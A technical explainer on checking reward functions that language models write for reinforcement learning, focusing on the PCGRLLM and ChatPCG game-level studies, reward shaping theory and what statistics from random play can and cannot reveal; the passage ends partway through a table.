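# Testing reward functions written by language models with short runs in the environment

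## How language models write reward functions, and what a check has to establish

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and after each action a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects as much reward as it can. Since about 2023, researchers have asked large language models to write the reward function from a plain-language description of the task. A full training run can take days, and a bad reward function can waste it or, worse, produce an agent that is very good at the wrong task. So researchers often test the code first by running it on sample inputs and looking at the numbers it returns, training on it briefly, or comparing its scores with a person's opinion of the same behaviour.

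### The dungeon task

In *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025), agents build levels for a small two-dimensional dungeon game but do not play it. Each agent receives a short story and must build a level in which a player could act it out. In one story, slightly simplified, the player must meet a bat, take the key and leave by the door.

The level is a 16-by-16 grid that starts out filled at random, except for a player and a door at the edges, which the agent cannot move. The agent goes over the whole grid three times, cell by cell, and chooses a tile for each cell, such as floor, wall or a monster. *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020) developed this way of turning level design into reinforcement learning. Its reward function compares the level before and after each change and rewards changes that bring the level closer to the goal.

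The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A random policy chooses them by chance. One recorded run of a policy, here one level from first tile to last, is a rollout, or trajectory. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Baek and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and one five hundred steps ahead for less than 1 percent. Training pushes the policy only towards high return, regardless of what else happens in the level.

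The most faithful reward for the dungeon might also be the simplest: 1 at the end if the finished level fits the story, 0 if it does not. This reward is sparse, and an untrained agent may never build a level that earns it. Every rollout then scores 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Khalifa and colleagues tried a random agent on their three level-building tasks, one of them a dungeon with a key and a door, and its success rate was 0 percent. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which the agent plays a level instead of building one, and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 3,000 practice rounds with only the sparse reward, agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time. With intermediate rewards that a person had written and tuned, they succeeded every time.

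A dense reward gives feedback at many steps, such as a point when a bat appears and another when the player can reach the key. Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping, and it can also change what the agent learns to do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which additions are harmless. Each state s gets a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising it looks, and the agent receives an added reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′. Over a rollout these terms cancel, except for one for the first state and one for the last, so the agent cannot earn extra reward by going in circles, and the best policy stays the same. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

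In the dungeon, let Φ be 1 when the level contains a bat and 0 when it does not. Placing the bat then gives a reward of 0.99, and erasing it gives −1. If the programmer rewards placing but forgets to penalize erasing, the agent can keep collecting reward by placing and erasing the same bat. Language models do not reliably stick to the safe form. One generated function that Baek and colleagues print adds 10 when the level comes to have exactly one key and subtracts 10 when that stops being true, which is nearly a potential. But it also adds 10 at *every step* on which the level has at most three of each monster, including when it has none. Over an episode, that bonus adds up to nearly 1,000 in discounted return. Most sensible levels get the bonus too, so its only harm may be to make the other terms relatively small, but that is hard to tell from reading the code.

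### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, pulled apart two things that the word "reward" tends to run together: the reward R on which the agent trains, and a separate fitness function F that scores how well it did. Write A(R) for the policy that training on R produces. The reward design problem is then to find

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all candidate rewards R,

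or in words, the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. A plainer name for F is the success metric. In the dungeon it answers the question whether the finished level fits the story.

R does not have to resemble F. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulated worlds, the agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Thirst did not count towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry but not thirsty (−0.01). Agents trained on it did better than agents trained on any reward built from fitness alone.

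If F is available, the obvious test of a reward function is to train an agent on it fully and measure F. This takes a lot of compute. Baek and colleagues train for 50 million steps on each reward function. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, say a full run for a production-level racing agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

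Often there is no F. Ma and colleagues note that success can be too vague or too complex to express as a number, as in "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship", which most people would recognise but few could measure. In other cases F exists but is too expensive to consult, as when it consists of human experts' verdicts. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, add that to write metrics for a new task, people must foresee what success will look like, and they have a language model derive the metrics as well. Level design has the same difficulty, and Earle (2024), in *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, describes its computable metrics as a proxy for a level's quality.

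The dungeon task does have a success metric, F, but it is less reliable than it looks. A program traces a path from the player to the key to the door and counts a monster as met if it is within two tiles of that path. The story puts the bat before the key, but a bat beside the door still counts, even if the player passes it after picking up the key. The scoring of extra monsters is also unclear. Under the formula that Baek and colleagues give, only the required monsters affect the score, so a level with a stray scorpion scores 1, but their worked example gives such a level 0.67. A success metric can misstate the task in the same ways a reward can.

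### What the model receives and what it returns

The prompts have changed little over the years. Those in *RF-Agent* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026) both open with "You are a reward engineer trying to write reward functions". The goal, an example of the function's inputs and outputs, and format requirements follow. For the dungeon, Baek and colleagues explain how the agent edits the level and supply an empty Python function called `compute_reward`, which takes the level before and after a change. They also list the tile numbers (wall is 2, bat 4, scorpion 5, key 7, door 8), but leave out the level's size so that the model does not write code that works for only one size. The story comes last, and the model then fills in the function.

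Methods differ in how much freedom the model has when it writes the reward function. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts systems in which the model fills in the parameters of a template, systems in which it writes code without restrictions, and systems that tie the code to a compact description of the environment. Methods also differ in how much of the environment they show the model. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) give it the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. The Gran Turismo group objects that complex environments rarely fit in one tidy file, so it provides only the names, types and comments of the variables and relies on the model's existing knowledge of physics and racing. Cardenoso and Caarls provide a description in plain language.

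One reason to have a language model write reward functions is that people are not very good at it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a small grid world based on the hunger-and-thirst problem, and 53 percent wrote a reward function whose best policy did not perform the task. A model can also draft reward functions cheaply. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra paid about $3 to $11 in model fees for a search over 30 candidate programs. The output is ordinary code that a person can read and edit, and the model does not have to run while the agent acts.

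The drafts vary widely, though. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate fails and that good ones turn up only over several attempts. On the key-and-door task, Wang and colleagues' single-attempt rewards averaged 58 percent success, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With a spread that wide, many runs must have ended near total success or total failure.

### From intention to behaviour

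A person has an intended task, which includes requirements they did not think to mention. They describe the task in words, and the language model interprets the description. The model then writes a reward function based on its interpretation, and training with that reward function produces behaviour. Errors can enter at each of these steps.

*From intention to words.* Someone who asks for the bat story presumably wants one or two bats, not forty, but the story doesn't specify a number. Baek and colleagues address this in their prompt by asking for a "reasonable number of monsters and keys" and as few monsters of other kinds as possible. Other gaps no doubt remain, since nobody writes down everything that would make a level bad.

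"Meet a bat" can mean that a bat stands near the route to the key, or only that there is a bat somewhere in the level. A model that interprets the phrase in the weaker sense will write clean, working code for the wrong task. The generated function with the monster bonus gives 5 points each for the presence of a bat, a scorpion and a spider, so it would also be a misreading of the bat story. Nobody can inspect a model's interpretation directly, so the evidence for it is the code the model writes and which behaviour it prefers when asked to compare them.

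*From reading to code.* In this type of error, the model interprets the task correctly but writes the wrong code, such as 5, the scorpion's number, where it needed 4. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found such mistakes in single-attempt rewards, where the code mixed up the numbers of the actions or looked up information the environment does not supply. When the prompt described the whole interface, every function passed their automated screen for these errors. The other common fault they found is harder to spot in the code. One function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, presumably as encouragement, and the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it. The agent solved the task about 5 percent of the time.

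*From code to behaviour.* Suppose the code is correct and gives a reward of 1 for a finished level in which the player meets the bat, then reaches the key, then the door. If the agent never builds such a level during training, it learns nothing. The policy that maximises the reward is the one the person wanted, but training doesn't find it. The outcome also depends on the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that a reward function that works with one algorithm can fail with another.

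Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended task, whether it comes from how the task was worded, how it was interpreted or how the reward was coded. Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward without doing the intended task. DeepMind compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers.

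### Which check examines which link

An ideal check would establish that, of all the behaviours training might produce, those with high return are the ones the person wanted. Each existing check covers only part of this.

Execution checks take the least compute. Wang and colleagues run new code on dummy inputs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off space with only a few basic functions. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and can retry up to three times. The Gran Turismo group calls each function on randomly chosen states and actions and sends failures back to the model until one runs. Jaswal and colleagues also check that the outputs have the right shape. These checks catch code that crashes, but they miss a function that runs without error and counts scorpions instead of bats.

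Checks on reward statistics also test the reward values themselves. *ChatPCG* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20 records from a game's logs. Checks that need more resources involve training, a judge, or people.

| Check | Procedure | Link it examines | A dungeon error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Run the code on sample inputs | Reading to code, crude faults only | Scorpions in place of bats |
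| Reward statistics | Compute rewards on random play or logs; look at their size, spread and share of zeros | Code to behaviour: whether there is a usable signal | A well-scaled reward for any monster at all |
| Probe run | Train briefly, then look at the results | Code to behaviour | A loophole the agent finds only after longer training |
| Ranking of rollouts | Order the same rollouts by return and by a judge's preference | Reading to code if the judge is the model; intention to code if it is the person who set the task | A misreading that the code and the judge share |
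| Human evidence | Ask people to compare, correct or demonstrate | Intention to words, and words to reading | Faults in levels that nobody showed them |

If researchers have a success metric, a probe run can also measure that, which tests the code against as much of the task as the metric captures. In the dungeon, the metric checks for a bat within two tiles of the path, either before or after the key. Without a metric, someone or something has to judge the levels. If the language model that wrote the reward is also the judge, and it interpreted "meet a bat" as "have a bat somewhere", it may well pass a level whose only bat is behind a wall in a far corner. The reward function will also score that level highly.

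## Running the reward on random play and revising it from the numbers

Code that runs can still return useless rewards. They may be zero at almost every step, or one term may be so large that the others make no difference. A quick way to check is to compute the reward on recorded play and look at the values. In self-alignment, a language model uses those values to revise the reward function without human help. Baek and colleagues applied this to game design in *ChatPCG* (2024), using logs of past matches. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), they replaced the logs with random play and added an outer loop that takes far more computation.

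### Twenty rows of match logs

Instead of the dungeon, *ChatPCG* uses a game in which four players fight a boss. The agent adjusts each player's health, armour, speed, attack range and attack damage, one player at a time. After an adjustment, the game runs a batch of simulated fights and records the results. The reward function receives eight measurements per player from these records, such as survival time and damage dealt per second, for a total of 32 numbers between 0 and 1.

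The procedure goes like this:

1. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives a description of the game, the available variables and the range in which the reward should fall. It also gets a short explanation of role differentiation, the principle that members of a team should have different jobs. It then proposes several ideas about what makes a team good.
2. It writes each idea as a separate small function, or module, and adds the modules up to make the reward.
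3. The researchers take 20 rows at random from 1,500 rows of logs, which come from matches between scripted players. They compute the reward on these rows, both in total and module by module.
4. The model receives summary statistics of the values, writes down one thing to improve and revises the function.
5. The scoring and revising repeat, for five revisions in all.

No agent trains during this process, so a round takes little more than a call to the language model. Scoring the modules separately helps to locate a fault. If one module returns 0.01 on every row, the others may still make the total look normal.

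In their public collection of prompts, Baek and colleagues include the function that came out of the fifth revision. It has two terms:

reward = 0.7 × diversity + 0.3 × balance

The diversity term takes the gap between the highest and lowest player in skills used, distance moved, damage dealt and damage taken, all per second, and averages the four gaps. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version used the smallest gap instead. If the gaps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, the old formula gives 0, however much the first three grow, and the new one gives 0.525. If the old version returned many values near zero on the 20 rows, which seems likely, the change was a sensible repair. But a team no longer has to differ on every measurement to score well, because a big difference in movement can now make up for no difference in damage.

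The balance term is 1 minus the average of two standard deviations across the four players, one for survival time and one for damage dealt. The function therefore penalises differences in damage dealt through the balance term and rewards them through the diversity term. The reward outweighs the penalty, since a gap of 1 adds 0.175 through diversity and subtracts at most 0.075 through balance.

Neither term measures winning. According to the prompt, the agent should adjust the characters "to achieve the target win rate", and in the experiments the target was that the players beat the boss 70 percent of the time. But the win rate is not among the 32 variables. Survival time is related to it, but the function uses only how similar the players' survival times are, so four players who all die at the same moment get a perfect score on that measure.

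Baek and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps on the unrevised and the revised rewards to see whether the revisions helped. They also tried hybrids that gave 97 percent of the weight to a hand-written reward for approaching the target win rate. Higher scores are better for both team differentiation (the average difference between pairs of players across seven character properties) and variety (how much the acceptable designs differ from one another).

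| Agent | Team differentiation | Win-rate error | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.356 | 0.44 | 0.154 |
| Generated reward, unrevised | 0.203 | 0.27 | 0.346 |
| Generated reward, revised | 0.404 | 0.39 | 0.207 |
| Hybrid, unrevised | 0.273 | 0.19 | 0.242 |
| Hybrid, revised | 0.231 | 0.21 | 0.153 |

With the purely generated reward, revision doubled team differentiation, which the group credits to self-alignment. The doubling is less impressive given that the random agent's teams scored 0.356 on differentiation without any training. Revision also raised the win-rate error from 0.27 to 0.39, most of the way to the random agent's 0.44, and reduced variety. In the hybrids, revision made all three measures slightly worse. Each figure averages only three runs, and the win-rate error of the revised reward had a standard deviation of 0.23, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

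The larger pattern in the results does fit the code. The agents produced different players but missed the target win rate, and the revised reward has a term only for differences between players. Nobody could have found this omission from twenty rows of logs, because a reward can have a reasonable mean and spread while leaving out half of the task.

### One random level and three numbers

The dungeon comes without logs, so in *PCGRLLM* Baek and colleagues generate data by having a random policy build one complete level. The policy makes three passes over 256 cells, or about 768 steps, and the reward function returns a value at each step. The language model then receives the code it wrote and three statistics: the mean of the rewards, their standard deviation and the percentage that are exactly zero. The rewards are no longer broken down by module.

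The model also has less freedom than in *ChatPCG*, where it could change formulas, as it did with the minimum and the mean. Under the new prompt, it is to "keep the existing function structure and tune small components like weights", leave the logic intact and focus on scale and sparsity. The prompt also includes the line "Do not hallucinate reward function." After each revision, the random policy builds another level and the model gets new statistics, five times in all.

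The all-or-nothing reward for the dungeon was too sparse. The scale of a reward also matters because the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains one part of a neural network to choose actions and another to predict the reward still to come. Huge rewards lead to large prediction errors, which take large updates to correct. The group's settings cap the size of each update. If the cap covers both parts of the network together, as it does in many implementations, the corrections to the predictions use up most of it and the choice of tiles hardly improves.

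The procedure is limited because the prompt sets no target for any of the three numbers, so the model has to decide for itself what a good mean would be. It is also limited because the new version of the function always replaces the old one, even if its statistics are worse. In the group's pseudo-code, the model is given the story when it first writes the function and again when it comments on finished levels, but not during self-alignment. At that stage it knows the task only from the code, the code's comments and whatever remains of the earlier conversation.

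### A worked example

The supplement to *PCGRLLM* prints one of these exchanges. A random policy had produced rewards with a mean of −646.65 and a standard deviation of 502.90, and 23.9 percent of them were zero. The model replied with a revised function and a list of what it had changed:

- It raised the reward for bats and scorpions to 5.
- It raised the penalty for spiders to 7.
- It raised the reward for keys to 4.
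- It raised the penalty for having more than two keys to 4.
- It raised the penalty for having more than three monsters in total to 6.

The supplement leaves out the code that produced the three numbers, but we can make some guesses about how they arose. The agent can place five types of tile, three of which are monsters, so a policy that picks evenly among the five will fill about 60 percent of the grid with monsters, or roughly 150. If the function subtracts 4 points for each surplus monster at every step, a random level earns about −600 per step.

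At least one term in the reward function probably penalizes the state of the level repeatedly. If the function rewarded only changes to the level, much as Ng and colleagues' potentials do, only the first and last scores would count. An average of −646 per step over 768 steps would then require the score to drop by almost 500,000, which is hard to reach with single-digit weights and 256 cells.

The simplest fix for the scale is to divide every weight by 500, which brings the mean to −1.29 and the standard deviation to 1.01. The best policy stays the same, because shrinking all returns by the same factor doesn't change their order. To address the large negative mean, the model could penalize each monster only once, when it appears, though that would count as changing the logic. The zeros look harmless, since three quarters of the steps already give some signal.

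Instead, each of the model's five changes increased a weight, which very likely pushed the scale further in the wrong direction. The higher penalties for spiders and for too many monsters lower the score of a random level that is full of both. The higher reward for bats and scorpions might offset this if the function gives it for each monster, but the model's list shows no sign that it worked this out.

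Nor can new weights do much about sparsity. Write the reward as

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures something about the level and each w is its weight. At a step where every f is zero, R is zero whatever the weights are. Changing the weights affects the share of zeros only in special cases, for instance when two terms had happened to cancel out, or when a weight was zero to begin with. To make a sparse reward denser, the model would have to change the f's, say by rewarding a bat that is *near* the path as well as one beside it. The prompt therefore asks for attention to sparsity and rules out most of the ways to improve it.

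The model's reasons don't refer to the statistics. It raises the bat and scorpion reward "to encourage their presence more strongly" and the key reward "to encourage collecting keys", although the agent builds levels and never collects anything. It seems to have interpreted the request as one to strengthen the design. The task prompt in the same supplement specifies a bat and as few other monsters as possible, so a reward for scorpions would contradict it, unless the exchange belongs to another story.

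Changing only the weights can also change the task. Dividing all of them by 500 is neutral, but raising them by different amounts changes which trade-offs the agent will make. If a bat adds 5 to the reward and a spider subtracts 7, a corner that contains both contributes −2, and the agent does better to clear it. If the bat added 7 and the spider subtracted 5, the agent would do better to keep both. A model that tunes weights is therefore making design decisions, and in this loop it makes them after seeing a level built at random.

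This is a single exchange, and other rounds may have gone better, but the group chose it as an illustration.

### Showing the model what the agent built

A random level is weak evidence of what a trained agent will build. *ChatPCG* returned nothing from the trained agent to the language model, which Baek and colleagues name as the main weakness of their earlier system. *PCGRLLM* therefore adds an outer loop, which they call feedback. After five rounds of self-alignment, an agent trains on the reward for 50 million steps and builds some levels. The language model receives these levels as grids of numbers, together with the reward code, and must identify one problem, explain how the reward caused it and propose a change. It then uses that advice to write a new reward function. The whole process, including self-alignment, runs for six iterations.

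The prompt suggests problems to look for. If the agent has failed to learn, the reward may be too sparse. If it keeps placing the same tile, the reward for that may be too high. If the function has become too complicated to predict, a simpler one might train better. These checks concern the results of training. Suppose the code confuses the tile numbers and rewards scorpions where the story has bats. The trained agent's levels will have scorpions along the path and perhaps no bats, and a model that compares the levels with the story has a fair chance of detecting the mistake.

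Gathering this evidence takes 300 million training steps over six iterations, whereas the thirty random levels used for self-alignment take about 23,000 steps, less than a ten-thousandth as many.

The model's comments can also be poor. In the printed example, it criticizes the levels for lacking a balanced mix of monster types, which the bat story does not require, and raises the penalty for imbalance from 0.1 to 0.3. It also identifies some keys as hard to reach and adds a reward computed by `evaluate_placement`, a function that does not exist and that a code comment describes as hypothetical. The model rewrites the whole reward in the next iteration, so such a line need not end up in training, but the advice on keys does not specify how to fix the problem.

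The group tried three ways of deciding which earlier function to revise. In chain prompting, the model always revises the latest one. In tree prompting, it revises the function whose trained agent scored highest on the success metric, unless it has already revised that one twice. Graph prompting adds two other high-scoring functions, with their scores, as examples. The tree and graph versions use the success metric to guide the search, and the group reports results on the same metric. Results got worse when the language model supplied the scores used to guide the search.

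### Did self-alignment help?

Baek and colleagues tested what each module contributes by running the system with neither module, with self-alignment only, with feedback only and with both. With neither, which they call zero-shot, the agent trains on the model's first reward function. Each score is a success metric from 0 to 1, averaged over levels that the trained agents built.

They reported this experiment in two versions. The first, from February 2025, used two stories. The revised version used four, with five random seeds per story, so each of its figures should summarise 20 training runs of 50 million steps. GPT-4o wrote the rewards in both versions. In the first, they also tried Llama 3.2, a 90-billion-parameter model from Meta.

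| Version and model | Prompting | Zero-shot | Self-alignment only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised, GPT-4o | Chain | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.099 | 0.281 |
| Revised, GPT-4o | Graph | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.135 | 0.420 |
| First, GPT-4o | Chain | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| First, GPT-4o | Tree | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.329 | 0.103 |
| First, GPT-4o | Graph | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
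| First, Llama 3.2 | Chain | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.239 | 0.472 |
| First, Llama 3.2 | Tree | 0.303 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.363 |
| First, Llama 3.2 | Graph | 0.149 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.383 |

In the revised version, the combination clearly scores highest. With self-alignment alone, the average score rises from 0.010 to 0.162 under chain prompting but falls from 0.053 to 0.009 under graph prompting. An average of 0.162 could come from 20 mediocre runs or from three successes and 17 failures, and the large standard deviations suggest the second. The group reports significance tests for some comparisons, but none that compares self-alignment directly with zero-shot, which would show whether revising from random play helps.

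There is another reason to distrust the 0.162. Chain and graph prompting differ in how they use earlier reward functions. If the self-alignment-only condition works like *ChatPCG*, with no outer loop, there are no earlier functions to use, and the two methods would differ only in details of the prompt. Yet one scored 0.162 and the other 0.009.

A side experiment in the first version gives a sense of how noisy the scores are. Using chain prompting, the group compared the usual feedback with generic tips and with no feedback. After six iterations, the scores were 0.156 with the usual feedback, 0.031 with generic tips and 0.099 with no feedback. But after the first iteration, before any feedback had been given, the scores were already 0.033, 0.034 and 0.086, respectively. The researchers had set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. They attribute the remaining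 variation to small differences in the prompts.

The score also depends on when the loop stops. In the first version, tree prompting with feedback scored 0.259 at the third iteration, 0.113 at the fifth and 0.329 at the sixth. The table reports the sixth. Averaged over the three kinds of prompting, feedback alone scored 0.083 after five iterations and 0.187 after six.

The first version based its headline result on that 0.187, reporting a 415 percent improvement over self-alignment alone, which averaged 0.045. The score was actually 4.16 times as high, an improvement of about 316 percent. The 0.187 also came from the condition without self-alignment. When GPT-4o used both modules, it averaged only 0.110. For Llama, the headline improvement was 40 percent, from 0.289 with self-alignment alone to 0.406 with both modules. The abstract of the journal version, which Baek and colleagues published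 in May 2026, drops both percentages and describes the performance as comparable to that of humans.

Llama's results are less erratic in that the combination scored highest with all three kinds of prompting. Its first attempts also scored much higher than GPT-4o's, averaging 0.251 against 0.031. Self-alignment alone again had no consistent effect. It left the score unchanged with chain prompting, lowered it slightly with tree prompting and doubled it with graph prompting.

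Self-alignment without feedback beat zero-shot in four of the table's eight rows and lost in the other four. When added to feedback, it raised the score in six of the eight rows, and by more than 0.1 in four of those six. If that difference is real, a possible explanation is that feedback lets the model rewrite the function freely, so each rewrite can get the scale wrong again, and a round of random play can then correct it.

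## What random play can and cannot reveal

The numbers from random play show whether a reward function gives an agent anything to learn from, but they are much weaker evidence about what the agent will learn. A reward function for the wrong goal can produce the same mean, spread and share of zeros as one for the right goal, and a random policy may never reach the levels where the two give different rewards.

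### Faults that show up in the numbers

A test on a few dummy inputs can miss a line that fails only in certain levels, such as a division by the number of keys when there are none. Running one random dungeon level calls the function on 768 real changes in the environment, so such a line has many more chances to fail. Undefined results are easy to spot because one makes the mean reward undefined. In training, an undefined result could spread through the updates and ruin the network.

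A constant reward runs without errors, but the policy can't learn from it. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual, and with a constant reward no action ever does. Nearly constant rewards make training slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this for language models, where the policy answers a prompt and a reward model scores the answer. Their proof uses the variance of the score across the answers the policy would give to the same prompt. The minimum time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

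The closest equivalent in the dungeon is the variance of the return across many levels built from the same starting grid. The standard deviation in *PCGRLLM* instead measures variation between the steps of a single level. A reward function that gave 1 on even steps and 0 on odd steps, whatever the agent built, would have a fairly high standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent could learn nothing from it.

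If nearly all rewards are zero, most random levels have the same return, and an untrained agent has little to learn from. A better agent might learn well from the same reward. Razin and colleagues show that one reward model can produce high variance for one language model and low variance for another. *RHyVE* (2026) makes a similar point about generated reward code: a reward that works well late in training may be too sparse or too badly scaled for a weak policy. A high share of zeros is therefore a reason to doubt that training will get started, but it doesn't mean the goal is wrong.

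Rewards of extreme scale can use up most of PPO's capped updates, and very small bonuses can also fail. Wang and colleagues found a few generated functions whose intermediate rewards were probably too small compared with the reward for finishing to guide the agent.

One component can also vary so much that it hides the others in the total reward. Suppose a reward adds a monster term with a standard deviation of 100 to an unrelated key term with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the total and the key term is about 0.01. To detect an effect of a given size on the key term, the agent needs roughly 5,000 times as many samples as it would if the monster term varied as little as the key term. Spotting this problem requires recording the components separately, which *ChatPCG* did and *PCGRLLM* does not.

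### The same statistics for the opposite goal

Suppose a reward function gives 1 when a change brings the level closer to the story, −1 when it takes the level further away and 0 when it makes no difference. In random play, 1 and −1 each occur with probability 0.25 and 0 occurs with probability 0.5, so the rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5.

If the code subtracts the new score from the old one instead of the reverse, every reward changes sign. Because −1 and +1 were equally common, the mean, the variance and the share of zeros all stay the same. But a level that had a return of 40 now has a return of −40. The best policy becomes the worst, so the agent will learn to take the story apart.

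This example needs symmetrical rewards, but a similar trick works for any reward in the dungeon. If a reward R has mean m in random play, then 2m − R has the same mean and standard deviation. Every dungeon episode has the same length, so the constant 2m adds the same amount to every return, and the minus sign reverses the order of all levels. In the exchange printed in *PCGRLLM*, the mean was −646.65, so the reversed reward would be −1,293.30 − R. Only the share of zeros could reveal the reversal, but it would fall from 23.9 percent to almost nothing, which looks like an improvement.

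### Different statistics for the same goal

The statistics can also look terrible when the reward function specifies the right goal. For example, potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, can change all three statistics without changing which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues proved this using action values. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action b, averaged over possible next states s′:

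Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxᵦ (Q(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. The action values under the shaped reward are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the actions keep their ranking. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones. If episodes end, the potential should be set to 0 after the last step, or the agent may gain by stopping in a state with a high potential.

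The sparse dungeon reward is 0 until the level is finished. If we add a constant potential of 64,665 with γ at 0.99, the reward at each step changes by 0.99 × 64,665 − 64,665 = −646.65. The mean becomes about as bad as in the printed exchange, and the share of zeros drops from nearly 100 percent to none. But the order of the levels stays exactly the same, and the agent gets no more guidance about which action to take.

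Ng and colleagues also point out that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. In a deterministic environment, the shaped reward is then 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent can tell at each step whether it has made a mistake. On logs from a perfect player, this reward would have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0 and 100 percent zeros, the same as an empty function.

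The statistics from random play do matter for how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial action values include the potential, so shaping in effect gives the agent a first guess at those values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial values and the environment's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences the potential encodes. A language model that adjusts the scale of a reward after random play may well speed up training, but it can't tell from these statistics whether the agent will learn the right behavior.

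### What a random policy never tries

With five actions, random play has a 1 in 15,625 (5⁶) chance of producing a particular sequence of six actions from any given starting step. An episode of 768 steps has 763 possible starting steps, so the sequence should occur about 0.05 times per episode. A particular sequence of ten should occur about 0.00008 times.

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of missing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the six-action sequence, the random policy must build about 60 levels. For the ten-action sequence it needs about 39,000 levels, or 30 million steps, more than half of a full training run in *PCGRLLM*. Self-alignment in that paper uses one level per revision. If the six tiles have to go in particular cells, for instance to wall off the door, the policy has only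 three chances per level, one on each pass, and needs more than 15,000 levels.

A trained policy can learn either sequence. If each correct action earns a little reward, the agent learns the early ones and reaches the later ones more often. Once it chooses each of the ten correct actions with probability 0.9, it completes the sequence in about 35 percent of attempts. The 3/p rule also works in reverse. If something never happens in n random levels, we can be 95 percent confident that it happens in fewer than 3/n of random levels, but this bound doesn't apply to a trained agent.

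Training has limits too. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) describes the worst case, which is the most extreme form of the dungeon's sparse reward. Exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, and nothing along the way hints at it. An algorithm may then have to try about half of all possible sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

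But Laidlaw and colleagues also found that random play can contain far more information than its summary statistics do. They enumerated every state of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, procedurally generated games and grid worlds. For each action in each state, they computed the average return if the agent took that action and then played at random. In 104 of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments and in 15 of the other 51.

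This suggests a better use of random play, which is to take an unfinished dungeon level, try each of the five tiles in the next cell, finish the level at random 100 times after each, and compare the average returns. That takes at most 384,000 steps, less than 1 percent of a full training run, and shows which tile the reward favours at that point. With enough repetitions, it would expose a reversed sign, provided somebody knows which tile should score highest. It tests only one cell, though. The environments in the study also had episodes of at most 200 steps, and in a 768-step episode the random tiles that follow may hide the effect of one choice.

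### Two levels under a printed reward function

The supplement to *PCGRLLM* includes a complete generated reward function, the one with the large bonus for having at most three of each monster. Most of its other terms reward or penalize changes in the level. It adds 5 when the level gains its first bat, first scorpion or first spider, and subtracts 5 when the last of that kind disappears. It subtracts 15 when the number of any kind of monster rises above three, and 10 when there is more than one key.

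Two finished levels are identical except for their monsters. One has a single bat beside the path, and the other has the same bat plus a scorpion and a spider. The table shows the values each level gets from the terms that reward changes.

| Term | Bat only | Bat, scorpion and spider |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exactly one player, one key and one door | 30 | 30 |
| At least one of each monster type | 5 | 15 |
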